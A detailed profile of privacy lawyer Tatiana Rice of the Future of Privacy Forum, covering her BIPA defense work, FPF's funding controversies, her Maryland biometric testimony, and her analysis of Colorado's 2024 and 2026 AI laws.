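# Tatiana Rice, privacy lawyer and Senior Director for US Legislation at the Future of Privacy Forum

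## Legal education, law firm practice and posts at the Future of Privacy Forum

Tatiana Rice is an American lawyer who leads work on US legislation at the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a non-profit think tank on data privacy and technology policy in Washington, D.C. Congress has passed neither a general law on artificial intelligence nor a comprehensive privacy law, which would give consumers the right to see, correct or delete their personal data across most industries. States have acted first on both, and Rice works with the legislators who draft these bills and the companies that will have to follow them. She has testified on privacy in Maryland, and she wrote FPF's analysis of the AI law that Colorado enacted in 2024. She spent her first years in practice at a firm that defends companies against privacy suits.

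### Education and the Carpenter case

Rice studied criminology at the University of Northern Iowa and then earned a J.D. at Washington University School of Law in St. Louis. *Shook Announces 2019 Fall Class* (2019), the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon's notice of that year's recruits, lists both degrees. In *Interview with Tatiana Rice* (Schleusner, 2025), she said she chose law because college had convinced her that only lawyers and legislators could change much in criminal justice, and a career aptitude test then indicated that she would make a good lawyer.

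At law school, Rice was a staff editor of the Washington University Jurisprudence Review, a journal of legal philosophy, according to its *Editorial Board* (2018) page. She also worked as a law clerk at the Justice Department and at the federal trial court for southern Illinois. *Tatiana Rice*, her Future of Privacy Forum staff biography, appears to place both posts during law school rather than after graduation, when some American lawyers clerk for a judge for a year or more.

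Rice credits the Justice Department post with turning her towards technology. The department was then handling Carpenter v. United States, a Supreme Court case about the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. FBI agents investigating a series of robberies had obtained a suspect's phone company records. The records showed which cell towers the phone of the suspect, Timothy Carpenter, had connected to over 127 days. They contained almost 13,000 location points and put him near several of the robberies. The agents had obtained them with a court order under a statute that required only reasonable grounds to think the records were relevant to an investigation. A search warrant, which the agents did not have, requires probable cause.

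The government relied on two decisions from the 1970s, which held that people who give information to a bank or a phone company can no longer expect it to stay private from the police. In June 2018 the Court voted five to four not to extend that reasoning to long-term location records. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a phone's owner has not really "shared" the data, because the phone logs its position without any decision by the owner and modern life is hardly possible without one. Police now generally need a warrant for such records, though the Court allowed for exceptions in emergencies and expressed no view on real-time tracking.

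Rice says she was fascinated by the problem of applying an eighteenth-century text to a new technology. She does not say that she worked on the case herself.

### Shook, Hardy & Bacon and the Illinois biometric law

Rice joined the Data and Discovery Strategies group in Shook, Hardy & Bacon's Washington office in 2019. Her title was again law clerk, but here it meant a graduate who had taken the bar exam and was not yet admitted to practice. By the last quarter of 2020 she was an associate, the title given in *Highly Automated and Connected Vehicles* (2020), an interview in the trade magazine Corporate Disputes. Neither the firm's notice nor her later biographies give the jurisdiction or date of her bar admission.

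The magazine described a practice in pre-trial strategy, data privacy and government investigations. FPF's biography also says she "led biometric compliance efforts" at the firm. The same words appear in *Tatiana Rice*, a profile from the Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, which suggests that both come from one text by Rice or FPF. Neither names a client or a case, and she was only a few years out of law school, so it is hard to judge how large the role was.

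Biometric data is data taken from the body that can identify a person, such as a fingerprint or a face scan. Unlike a card number, a thumbprint cannot be replaced if it is stolen. The Future of Privacy Forum's *When is a Biometric No Longer a Biometric?* describes two competing views of what the term should cover. Some academics and civil society groups would include any data taken from the body. Many companies would include only data used to identify someone or verify their identity, which would exclude a camera that detects a face only to focus. Most state laws follow the narrower definition.

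The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), passed in 2008, covers fingerprints, voiceprints, retina and iris scans, and scans of hand or face geometry. A company must tell people what it is collecting and why, get their written consent, publish a schedule for destroying the data, keep it secure and not sell it. Texas and Washington State impose similar duties, but BIPA also lets individuals sue over violations (a private right of action). *Biometrics*, Rice's 2025 slides for Washington State's Privacy Week, lists the attorney general as the only enforcer in the other two states.

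A successful plaintiff can recover $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one. Defendants could argue that people who had suffered no actual harm had no right to sue until January 2019, when the Illinois Supreme Court rejected that argument in Rosenbach v. Six Flags. An amusement park had taken a fourteen-year-old's thumbprint for a season pass without written consent. Nobody alleged that the park had misused the print, but the court held that violating the boy's rights was enough to sue over.

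Biometric Update's *Law firm adds more biometric privacy litigators* reported that law firms expected more suits after the ruling, and more followed. Strom (2019), in *As Biometric Privacy Cases Surge, Shook Hardy Hires 2*, cited an estimate of three or four new cases a day from Melissa Siebert, one of two litigators Shook had just hired for this work. Employers who used fingerprint scanners as time clocks were common targets. Siebert called the enlarged team "the BIPA super group on the defense side". Rice joined Shook later that year.

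Siebert also told Strom that nobody yet knew whether to count violations per worker or per scan. An employee who clocks in and out on 250 working days is scanned 500 times. At the negligent rate, the employer could owe $500,000 if every scan counts, or $1,000 if the worker counts once. In February 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that every scan counts, in a case against the hamburger chain White Castle, which estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. The court added that trial judges could award less. In August 2024 the state amended BIPA to limit each person to one recovery for repeated scans by the same method, and to let companies obtain consent by electronic signature. Judges at first disagreed over whether the limit applied to pending suits.

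Damages were large even without per-scan counting. In 2022, the railway BNSF lost the first BIPA case to reach a jury verdict. The award was $228 million, or $5,000 for each of 45,600 truck drivers, though BNSF later settled for $75 million. Rice's January 2025 slides give the award as $428 million, apparently by mistake. They also list per-scan violations without the 2024 limit, so they are a better guide to the pressure on companies than to the exact law at that date.

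They also show what compliance advice in this field involves. A company should get express consent when it enrols someone in a recognition system. It needs a policy stating why it collects the data and when it will delete it, and it should encrypt or hash the stored templates. BIPA litigation has also raised questions about whether a company "possesses" a fingerprint that never leaves the customer's own device, and when a photograph becomes biometric data (possibly when software extracts a face template from it). Vendors who supply the technology may be liable as well as their customers, since BIPA generally applies to both.

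In the 2020 magazine interview about self-driving vehicles, Rice took a defense lawyer's perspective, advising manufacturers to test as much as possible and "over-document every precaution taken" because the record would help them against a regulator or plaintiff who alleged carelessness. She also said that regulators wanted to act against biased software, but the company using it was often not the one that had built the faulty model. She left open whether that company should be liable. Colorado's legislators later addressed the same problem by giving separate duties to the developers of AI systems and the deployers who use them.

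### What FPF does and who pays for it

Rice told Schleusner that she moved into policy to have more public-interest impact. FPF publishes analyses of bills, files comments with government agencies, trains officials and company staff, and brings the two groups together. She calls it a "non-advocacy organization" whose role with lawmakers is "purely educational". She says FPF staff ask a legislator what problem the bill should solve, explain how California or the European Union approached it, and warn of unintended consequences. They might suggest narrowing a bill on artificial intelligence to chatbots. FPF can do this without endorsing anything, but its advice can still change whom a law covers, so it matters who pays for that advice.

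More than 90% of the Future of Privacy Forum's (FPF's) funding comes from the private sector, according to a February 2025 statement by its chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, which appears with FPF's *FPF no longer coordinates the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group* (2024). FPF's members include more than 200 companies, over 45 academics and over 20 members from civil society, according to Rice's slides. FPF's membership page says start-ups and non-profits can join for $15,000. For $35,000, a company gets a seat on the advisory board and detailed tracking of privacy legislation. For $100,000 or more, FPF staff are available to consult on the company's internal programmes or product reviews, and FPF's leaders offer strategic guidance on policy.

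The same page includes a promise of "independent and objective analysis", and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Advisory Board* states that advisers do not necessarily endorse FPF's positions. A company can be a paying member of the organisation that briefs the legislator who wants to regulate it, though none of this shows that any member has bought a position.

Critics have complained about FPF's funding since it launched in 2008 with money from the telecommunications company AT&T. Mark (2008), in *AT&T Launches Google Privacy Attack*, recommended "a healthy dose of transparency" to the new group. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, said that neither it nor the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had heard of FPF. The Intercept (2019) later criticised privacy think tanks that take corporate money, though it did not mention FPF. Its main example was the Center for Democracy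 and Technology, whose draft federal bill would have overridden both BIPA and California's privacy law. The Center replied that it kept "clear lines between funding and policy positions".

By 2025 the louder criticism came from the opposite side, from people who thought FPF was promoting regulation. FPF had been convening the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, which included more than 200 state lawmakers from over 45 states, and Rice had spoken for FPF when it announced the group's expansion in October 2024. Critics linked the group to state bills on discrimination by AI. *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants for 'hiding' work*, a press report on the website of one critic, the R Street Institute, notes that the bills annoyed both free-market and consumer groups. Free-market groups feared slower innovation, while consumer groups objected to an exemption for decisions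 with "sufficient human review", which they thought a rubber stamp could satisfy.

Polonetsky replied on 25 February 2025 that lawmakers set the group's agenda and that FPF had served as a neutral facilitator. He wrote that FPF had played no role in the Texas bill and had taken no position on it, and that none of its government grants paid for its work on state legislation. He still withdrew FPF from the group to protect its non-partisan reputation.

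Six weeks later Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), sent Polonetsky a letter demanding documents and the names of any staff registered to lobby. He wrote that FPF calling itself a mediator did not mean it "lacks a point of view", and cited Rice's comments on a Connecticut AI bill and her article on the Colorado law as part of his evidence. His best-documented charge was that FPF had changed a press release after President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. The February 2024 release had announced two federal grants as advancing the order. FPF retitled it and removed its references to equity, and Cruz cited an archived copy of the original. He also suggested that the grants had influenced FPF's work in the states, but he offered little evidence beyond the timing, and Polonetsky had already denied it.

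An organisation can be criticised from opposite directions and still not be neutral. Rice's term "non-advocacy" is fair in a narrow sense, since FPF can explain a bill without backing or opposing it. The term is less convincing if it means that FPF has no influence on what bills contain, because the service she describes is helping lawmakers reconsider a draft.

### Her posts since leaving the firm

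None of Rice's biographies gives the date she joined FPF, but it was probably in 2021 or 2022. She was still at Shook in the last quarter of 2020, and by February 2023 she was Senior Counsel, apparently her second title at FPF. In her earlier post, as Policy Counsel, she led FPF's work on biometrics, according to *Tatiana Rice*, a profile from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). She holds the IAPP's certification in European data protection.

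As Senior Counsel, she continued her biometrics work and took on other work that, according to her Sedona Conference profile, included comments to the Federal Trade Commission, testimony to state legislatures, and analysis of how civil rights law applies to AI. She still had that title in February 2024, when she commented on the Connecticut bill. FPF's announcement of 21 October 2024 listed her as Deputy Director for U.S. Legislation, and by January 2025 her slides listed her as Director, U.S. AI Legislation. By August 2025 she was Senior Director for U.S. Legislation. She told Schleusner that this broader post covers AI, young people's privacy and safety, connected vehicles and biometrics. FPF still listed her as Senior Director in November 2026.

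## Biometric and consumer privacy work

In her first post at FPF, Rice led its biometrics work, analysed federal bills and agency rules, and taught policymakers about privacy, according to her IAPP profile. Legislators in several states were trying to follow Illinois, Texas and Washington in passing biometric laws, and in February 2023 she testified on one such bill in Maryland. Her two-page statement, a good example of how FPF educates lawmakers, deals almost entirely with drafting problems.

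### The Maryland hearing

StateScoop's *Maryland lawmakers debate biometrics crackdown* reported that an earlier Maryland bill, HB 259, would have required written consent and let customers sue. Senator Brian Feldman's SB 169 also required consent, with exceptions, and gave people the right to see their biometric data and demand its deletion.

The Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2023) lists AARP, which represents older Americans, as supporting the bill. Police organisations and technology, telephone, insurance and car industry groups opposed it. Rice spoke by video on 8 February and is listed under "INFO", the category for witnesses who take no side, which is the Future of Privacy Forum's usual practice.

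The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, urged the committee to include a strong private right of action (EPIC, 2023). The technology trade association CCIA (2023) objected that the compliance requirements went "far beyond protecting biometric data". Rice's statement does not mention enforcement, although the right to sue had made BIPA so expensive for companies. Five weeks later, however, she said on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal (BTLJ) podcast that without meaningful enforcement a privacy law is "kind of moot", and that state attorneys general do not always have the expertise or staff to provide that enforcement.

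### Photographs and face templates

SB 169 excluded photographs and video or audio recordings from its definition of biometric data. Some such exclusion is sensible, since few people would want a law that required consent for every holiday picture, but face recognition systems are built from photographs. Software locates points on a face, measures the distances and ratios between them, and stores the results as numbers called a template. High-end systems use up to 1,000 measurements, according to Rice's 2025 slides. The company links the template to a name, and a new picture of the same person should produce a close match.

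In *FPF Written/Verbal Testimony for 2/8/23 Hearing* (2023), Rice warned that a company could use the exclusion to escape liability for this process. One example from her podcast interview is Clearview AI, which built its system by copying people's photographs from social media. Under Maryland's wording, such a company could argue that it had collected only photographs.

Companies had already made a similar argument in Illinois, where BIPA also excludes photographs, so Maryland would have risked the same litigation. The companies claimed that the exclusion also covered data derived from photographs, and federal judges mostly disagreed. *Untag Me*, a note in the Cardozo Law Review, treats the companies' reading as the natural one and tries to explain why the judges rejected it.

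Rice recommended the wording of Connecticut's privacy law, which excludes photographs, recordings and any data generated from them "unless such data is generated to identify a specific individual". The law therefore does not cover a picture on a restaurant's website or software that only counts the faces in it, but it does cover a template that the restaurant makes to recognise a returning customer. The template is covered only because of the "unless" condition. Virginia's law, which the Future of Privacy Forum lists beside Connecticut's in a table of definitions, excludes data generated from photographs without any such condition.

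Rice's paraphrase suggests that Connecticut's law also covers a photograph used to identify someone. But the condition, read literally, applies only to data generated from the photograph. This reading would stop a company from claiming that its templates are exempt, but would give people no rights over photographs it had collected but not yet processed.

### Access and deletion requests

According to Rice, SB 169 would have been the first American law specifically on biometrics to let people see and delete their data. BIPA requires companies to destroy the data on a schedule but does not let people demand earlier deletion.

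The bill referred to "verified" requests without defining them. A company that acts on an impostor's request may hand over data that the victim can never change, or delete data and lock the victim out of the account it protected. Rice noted that the bill did not require companies to warn someone when they suspected a fraudulent request. She also pointed to California, where a business can verify a request by matching details from the person against details it already holds. Matching is harder for a company that holds little besides the template, since it may have to ask for more personal data before it can delete any.

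SB 169 also did not require service providers and other third parties to delete their copies. Many employers use fingerprint time clocks supplied by a vendor, and the vendor may store the fingerprint templates. An employer could delete its own records and comply fully with the bill while the vendor kept the templates.

### Security exemptions and a fingerprint at the door

SB 169 let a company skip consent when a law required the biometric data, or when the company used it for security or to prevent fraud, as long as it gave conspicuous notice. The exemption from deletion was far narrower, covering only people in the state's "voluntary exclusion program", which Rice understood to be for people who want to ban themselves from Maryland's casinos.

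Suppose a laboratory uses fingerprints to open its doors. It posts a notice and enrols a new worker without asking for consent, because the scanner serves a security purpose. A month later, the worker asks the laboratory to delete the fingerprint template. The worker is not on the casino list, so the laboratory must delete it, and the worker's fingerprint no longer opens the doors. The laboratory can issue a key card, which is easier to lend or steal, or break the law by keeping the template. If another statute requires fingerprint access, the laboratory must break one of the two laws.

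Rice suggested that the legislature "consider better aligning" the two exemptions. Her argument about security favours doing so by widening the exemption from deletion rather than narrowing the exemption from consent. On this point she was close to Chamber of Progress (2023), a technology coalition whose partners include Amazon and Apple. The coalition opposed the bill for putting "unworkable hurdles" in the way of businesses that use biometrics for security. In 2025, Texas passed a law with a broad exemption of its own, which frees AI systems used for security or fraud prevention from the state's biometric notice and consent rules, according to Biometric Update's *Texas and Colorado take diverging paths on biometric privacy*.

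Under a wide exemption, the laboratory worker could not refuse the scan or have the data erased, and almost any employer can describe a scanner as a security measure. A legislature could instead let the employer keep the template only while the worker needs access, or require the employer to offer another way to enter.

Rice told BTLJ that she had met this problem as a customer, when an Airbnb building required face recognition for entry. She offered to show her driver's licence instead and was told she could stay somewhere else. It was the day before check-in, and other rooms cost much more by then. "I had no recourse," she said. She nonetheless did not propose a right to an alternative in her Maryland statement.

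Her advice had both drawbacks and benefits for the companies that fund FPF. The changes on photographs and vendors would have extended the bill's reach, while the change on security would probably have reduced it.

### What Maryland enacted instead

SB 169 did not become law. In September 2026, Illinois, Texas and Washington were still the only states with standalone biometric laws, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *It's Just Math*. Maryland instead passed a comprehensive privacy law in 2024, the Maryland Online Data Privacy Act, which took effect in October 2025. It classes biometric data as sensitive, bans its sale, and allows a company to collect it only where strictly necessary for a product or service the consumer requested. Its definition of biometric data treats photographs much as Connecticut's does, but that wording was already in use elsewhere, and there is no evidence that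 Rice's testimony led Maryland to adopt it. The act would not help the laboratory worker because it does not protect people in their role as employees.

When the Berkeley Technology Law Journal asked how states could better protect biometric information, Rice answered, "Pass comprehensive privacy law!" She reasoned that the same data can serve different purposes. The way a person walks can identify them, but it can also suggest Parkinson's disease, and a law limited to identification would not cover that medical inference.

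She also predicted that other states would struggle to pass biometric laws until Illinois reformed BIPA or Congress set a national standard. Illinois's 2024 amendments to BIPA included a change on electronic signatures that she had called for in the interview. No other state has since passed a standalone biometric law. Colorado added biometric rules to its existing privacy act in 2024, including deletion requirements that Venable's *Biometric Data in Focus* (2026) describes as more prescriptive than BIPA's. In June 2026, Vermont became the twenty-third state with a comprehensive privacy law, by the Future of Privacy Forum's count.

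Her biographies mention testimony to "state legislatures" but do not name them. The Maryland file name refers to HB 33, the House version of the bill, so she may have prepared the same text for both chambers.

### The Federal Trade Commission's abandoned rule

In August 2022 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, asked in its *Commercial Surveillance and Data Security ANPR* (2022) whether it should write rules on how companies collect, use, keep and sell personal data. This was an advance notice, so the agency would next have had to publish a proposed rule and invite comments again, as EPIC (2022) explained.

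FPF filed its comments on 21 November 2022, the last day allowed. According to her Sedona Conference profile, Rice "filed comments" on the notice. FPF did not name the authors in its announcement, so it is unclear how much of the argument was hers.

The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices, and has mostly done so case by case. Privacy lawyers study its settlements for guidance, but a settlement binds only the company that signed it. In *FPF Urges Federal Trade Commission to Craft Practical Privacy Rules*, FPF asked the agency to turn the main lessons of those settlements into general rules. Companies would have to publish clear policies, keep their promises, maintain reasonable security and respect people's privacy choices. FPF also wanted the FTC to explain when discrimination by an algorithm counts as unfair. FPF still considered a comprehensive federal law the better solution.

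The rulemaking went no further. Privacy Daily's *FTC Moving Forward With Trump-Compliant COPPA Rule* (2025) was labeled "Broad Privacy Rule Shelved", and that September the FTC still called the rule "potential". The FTC's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026) prioritizes enforcement over rulemaking and mentions the surveillance rule only in a footnote.

The FTC took enforcement action against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used face recognition from outside vendors to catch shoplifters. The system generated thousands of false matches, with a notable error rate for women and people of colour, and innocent customers were accused and detained. The FTC treated this as an unfair practice, and Rice's slides describe the case as the agency's first use of its unfairness power against algorithmic discrimination. In 2020 she had left open whether a company should answer for faulty software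 bought from a vendor. In 2025 she advised that buying from a vendor is "not enough", and that the company using the software must test it for accuracy and bias, check data quality and train its staff.

### The definition of biometric data in 2026

The same FTC statement withdraws the agency's 2023 policy on biometric information, partly because the policy took a "remarkably broad approach" that "exceeds existing law". The scope of the term was already in dispute in October 2021, when the White House asked for views on biometrics and received more than 130 responses. The Future of Privacy Forum's briefing on the responses separated verification (is this the person they claim to be?) and identification (who is this?) from detection (is there a face here?) and characterisation (does this person look happy?). Respondents disagreed over whether biometric rules should cover detection and characterisation.

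Those who wanted a broad definition argued that a system can harm people without identifying them. Software meant to judge honesty from eye movements is unreliable, and diagnostic tools can work less well on darker skin. Companies replied that blanket rules would also cover automatic captions and cameras that count shoppers. They preferred to address bias through rules for particular uses. FPF concluded that the argument over the definition might be distracting policymakers from the harm done by unfair or inaccurate profiling.

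Rice made a similar argument to BTLJ. She considered detection low-risk and thought lawsuits over car sensors that detect pedestrians reflected a misunderstanding. She was much more critical of emotion recognition in hiring, which she called "kind of snake oil" and thought likely to misjudge neurodivergent applicants. But she wanted to address it through broader privacy laws, not a broader definition of "biometric". That solution may fall short because most comprehensive privacy laws also limit biometric data to identification, so they may not cover inferences about mood either.

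The dispute was still open in 2026. *It's Just Math*, published on 24 September, examines a new exemption that several states are considering. Its title appears to echo the argument that a template is only a set of numbers. Jordan Francis, a senior policy counsel at FPF, wrote the paper and thanked Rice and two colleagues for research support and feedback, so its arguments are not necessarily hers.

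Rice had addressed that reasoning in 2023, when discussing a suit against Apple. An Illinois appeals court had ruled that Apple did not collect or possess Face ID data, because Face ID turns a face into numbers and keeps them on the phone. Rice called Apple's method the "gold standard" of security and did not want the law to punish companies for using it. But she said companies with good security still need consent and a deletion schedule.

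Her objection would be stronger against an exemption for templates stored on a company's own servers. Even if nobody can reconstruct a face from a template, a company can still use it to identify the person it came from in a crowd. If a state excludes both photographs and templates, a company could run a face recognition system without handling any data that the law defines as biometric.

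## Analysis of state AI legislation and the Colorado laws

Rice had begun working on AI before she became FPF's director for AI legislation. Her Future of Privacy Forum biography on the website of Tech Policy Press, a technology policy magazine, dates from when she was Deputy Director and still led the biometrics work. It credits her with "independent analysis" of how AI and civil rights law intersect, but the testimony to state legislatures it describes was on privacy proposals, not AI bills.

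Civil rights law already forbids employers, landlords and lenders to discriminate by race or sex, whether or not they use software to make decisions. Legislators must decide whether that is enough or whether companies should also have to look for discrimination in their AI systems before it harms anyone. Colorado's 2024 act imposed these extra duties, but its 2026 replacement dropped most of them and relied on existing law. Rice analysed the first act for FPF in 2024. While the replacement was still a bill, she charted it section by section in *SB 189*, with "key takeaways" for FPF's members. She then compared the two acts in FPF's *Colorado Revises Its AI Act* in May 2026.

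### The 2024 act

SB 24-205 was meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful differential treatment of, or impact on, a protected group that results from the use of an AI system. It covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made, or were a substantial factor in making, consequential decisions about education, employment, lending, government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

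Developers and deployers both owed consumers a duty of reasonable care, which Rice compares to the ordinary negligence standard. Most of the act set out what that care required. A developer had to give its customers documentation on training data, known limits and possible biases, and publish a summary of its high-risk systems. A deployer had to keep a risk management policy, assess each system's impact every year, and tell people about the system before using it on them. Both had to notify the attorney general if they discovered that a system had caused discrimination.

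A company that did all this gained a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care, which the attorney general would have needed evidence to overcome. A company that found and fixed its own violation also had a defense if it followed a recognised framework, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's. Deployers with 50 or fewer full-time employees were exempt from some duties if they met certain conditions.

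None of this took effect. Governor Jared Polis had signed the act with open reservations about its effect on innovation. Talks on a revision failed in 2025, but legislators postponed the start to June 2026. Polis then convened a working group, and Senator Robert Rodriguez, who had sponsored the original act, put most of the group's proposals into SB 26-189. Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) and CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). Rice's post incorrectly gives the date as 15 May.

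### A rejected job applicant under both laws

Suppose a Denver company with 200 employees buys software that scores résumés from 0 to 100, and the company rejects every applicant who scores below 60. An applicant who spent four years out of paid work raising children scores 48. The software has also misread the dates of one of her jobs.

Under the 2024 act, the vendor would have had to warn the employer of possible biases, and the employer would have had to assess the software within the year. A competent assessment might have found that the software marked down career gaps and therefore rejected more women than men. The employer would have told the applicant beforehand what the software was for and how it reached a result. After the rejection, she could have learned the main reason, how much the software contributed, and what data it used. She could have corrected the dates and, if technically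 feasible, appealed to a human.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* classifies the same software as automated decision-making technology (ADMT), because it processes personal data and its score "materially influences" the decision. The employer must still give notice before using it, but a prominent link near the application form is enough. Within 30 days of the rejection, the employer must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. It must also explain how to ask for the software's name, version and developer and for the types and sources of data used. The act does not require the employer to give the principal reason for the rejection, so the applicant could learn that a named program had scored her résumé but not that she was rejected because of the career gap.

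The applicant can have the dates corrected. This right comes from the Colorado Privacy Act, which ordinarily excludes job applicants, but the 2026 act lifts that exclusion for corrections. She cannot have the score corrected, because the right does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. She can also ask for a review by a trained person who has the authority to reverse the decision, considers the primary evidence and does not simply default to the score. The employer must provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and an employer that had rejected 5,000 people might argue that reviews were not commercially reasonable.

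Neither the 2024 act nor the 2026 act lets a job applicant sue over a missing notice or a refused review, since only the attorney general enforces those duties. Under either act, an applicant who suspects sex discrimination can sue under existing discrimination law. The 2026 act adds rules for dividing fault between the employer and the vendor. The vendor is liable only to the extent that the employer used the software as the vendor intended or marketed it, so a vendor that sold it only for scheduling interviews would not be liable if the employer used it for something else. Rice concludes that developers now need clear specifications and deployers need proof that they followed them.

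The applicant's main difficulty would be finding evidence, because she sees only her own rejection, and this kind of bias appears only when somebody compares the results for many men and women. Rice argues that the remaining disclosures still help people bring discrimination claims. The applicant would learn from them that software was involved, which she might not otherwise have known, but not how other women fared.

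Rice also warns that companies may find the courts less predictable without prescribed controls or safe harbors. This loss is smaller than it sounds because the presumption of reasonable care applied only to the duty created by the 2024 act, which Rice notes left existing discrimination law in place. An employer facing a discrimination suit therefore keeps its existing defenses but loses assessments that might have helped its case or the applicant's.

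### Why Colorado changed course

According to Rice, industry groups argued that compliance would cost small businesses the most because they could not staff a full governance programme. Other critics called the law ideological, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, raised a similar objection in a constitutional challenge. The political mood in 2025 favoured deregulation, and other states failed to pass comparable laws, leaving Colorado an outlier. Labour, consumer, privacy and civil rights groups kept supporting the act. Rice thinks their influence may explain why the replacement defines covered decisions broadly and has fewer exemptions.

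She also points out that the 2024 act and its 2026 replacement were drafted by different people. Rodriguez had borrowed much of the 2024 act from privacy law, including its test of a "material, legal, or similarly significant effect". The governor's office drafted the replacement and dropped much of that vocabulary. The change matters because many companies must comply with both the 2026 act and the Colorado Privacy Act, which now describe similar things in different words.

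Rice's more general explanation is that companies differ in their attitudes to risk. A large, cautious company may want detailed rules because it can afford to follow them and wants to be sure it is complying. A start-up may prefer vague rules, even if that means risking a lawsuit that might never come. Rice thinks Polis chose the approach that suited start-ups. Her theory is plausible, but she cites no companies that reasoned this way, and business groups later complained about vagueness in the new act's enforcement.

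### Whether the new act is narrower

The law firm Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* calls the 2026 framework "decidedly narrower". This is plainly right about the duties, and Rice agrees. But she disagrees about which technologies, decisions and companies the act covers, finding its coverage broader in some respects and narrower in others.

The 2026 act sets a stricter test for which technology it covers. The 2024 act covered technology whose output assisted a decision and was capable of altering it, while the 2026 act requires the output to be more than a trivial factor and to actually affect the outcome. If a recruiter consults a score but would have rejected the applicant anyway, the 2024 act would probably have applied, but the 2026 act may not.

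Other changes could widen the act. Rice's best evidence is the removal of the exemption for small deployers, which means that a twenty-person firm that screens résumés must give the same notices as a large one. A decision also now need only "relate to" someone's access to a job, a loan or another covered area, without the old requirement of a significant effect. This change is less conclusive, because the act separately excludes low-stakes and routine decisions. Rice also counts "delay" as a newly covered effect, but the text mentions delay only in connection with prices and other terms.

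Rice writes that both laws cover the same areas of life, but the 2026 act as signed omits legal services and limits housing to the lease or purchase of residential property. Her chart of the earlier bill listed legal services, so the post may have repeated a point that was no longer true.

She also writes that the new act covers only hiring, not other decisions about employees. The relevant phrase is "employment or an employment opportunity that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship". She is right if the clause beginning "that creates" qualifies both nouns, but if it qualifies only "opportunity", the act covers employment decisions generally. Other parts of the text support the second reading, since they count employees as consumers and include reduced compensation among adverse outcomes.

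Two months later Rice signed an FPF letter, *Pre-Rulemaking for the Automated Decision-Making Technology (Senate Bill 26-189)* (2026), that treated the point as unsettled. The letter gives the example of software that picks employees for dismissal, which doesn't create an employment relationship but arguably relates to the terms of one. The attorney general's August draft rules cover promotion, pay and discipline as well as hiring, according to *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, a guide by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips. An employer that relied on the May post could have left out much of what it needed to check.

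Her summary also overstates how lenient enforcement is toward companies. She says they get 60 days to cure a violation before facing penalties. Under the act, the attorney general must offer that period only if a cure seems possible, and need not offer it for knowing or repeated violations. The cure provision expires on 1 January 2030. She also says deployers cannot use a contract to shift liability to developers. The act bars developers from shifting liability to deployers too, though an exception can protect a developer whose customer misused its product.

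### The positions on Colorado's rules

The act requires the attorney general, Phil Weiser, to adopt rules on disclosures and consumer rights by 1 January 2027. Rice predicted in May that these rules could matter more than any further legislation, since Rodriguez was retiring and few others could push a new bill through. In an FPF letter of 13 July, Rice and her colleagues Justine Gluck and Daniel Hales asked Weiser to bring the act closer to the Colorado Privacy Act.

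The letter's most consequential suggestion was to borrow a threshold from existing privacy law, such as California's, under which technology must "replace or substantially replace" human judgment to be covered. In California, software does not meet that test if someone who understands the output analyses it with the other relevant information and has the authority to decide. Colorado's privacy rules already distinguish a person who glances at a computer's output from one who considers it seriously and can change the result, but the 2026 act's definition of covered technology does not.

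If the Denver employer hires a recruiter who reads every résumé alongside its score, the 2026 act still applies if the score affects the result. Under California's test, the act might not apply, and a rejected applicant would then lose the notice, the explanation and the review. FPF argues that California's standard would be more predictable and that serious human review lowers the risk. But an outsider can hardly tell how seriously a recruiter reads, and a recruiter who sees a score of 48 first may read the résumé differently. Weiser also probably could not make this change by rule, because the legislature wrote its own definition, which expressly includes scoring and ranking.

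FPF also proposed letting companies offer either an opt-out from automated decisions or an appeal afterwards, as California does. It called requiring both for the same activity "duplicative rather than protective". That is convincing for people who opt out, since they have no automated decision to appeal, but anyone who missed the opt-out link would still need the appeal.

FPF's advice on vendors would help applicants. The act requires developers to disclose "known risks", and FPF suggested in its letter that these include whatever deployers need to know to comply with privacy and discrimination law. In its example, the vendor of a college admissions tool would hand over the results of any tests for unequal effects by race, sex or age. This would restore some of the information on bias that the legislature had removed. But the 2026 act does not require vendors to test their products, so some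 may have no results to hand over.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center and its allies wanted to address that gap more directly. EPIC (2026) asked for risk assessments before deployment, clearer notices and a limited right to cure, to close "loopholes in the legislative text". Assessments would give companies a reason to find problems they might prefer not to know about. But the legislature had just repealed a requirement for assessments, so Weiser would struggle to justify restoring one by rule.

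The US Chamber of Commerce wanted lighter regulation. In *Colorado ADMT Comments*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on its behalf for a tailored scope, sector-specific guidance and consistency with existing frameworks. FPF was close to the Chamber on consistency and a narrower threshold, but closer to EPIC on what vendors should disclose. In its letter, FPF also told a regulator what he "should" do on disputed points, which goes beyond the purely educational role Rice has described.

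Weiser published draft rules on 11 August. They set standards for material influence, disclosures and human review, and extended duties to "midstream" developers, according to the privacy law blog Byte Back (2026). Rice had written in May that the act set no deadline for answering consumers' requests. The draft rules added one, requiring companies to acknowledge a request within ten days and respond within 45. The American Financial Services Association's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* (2026) noted with approval that these deadlines follow California's.

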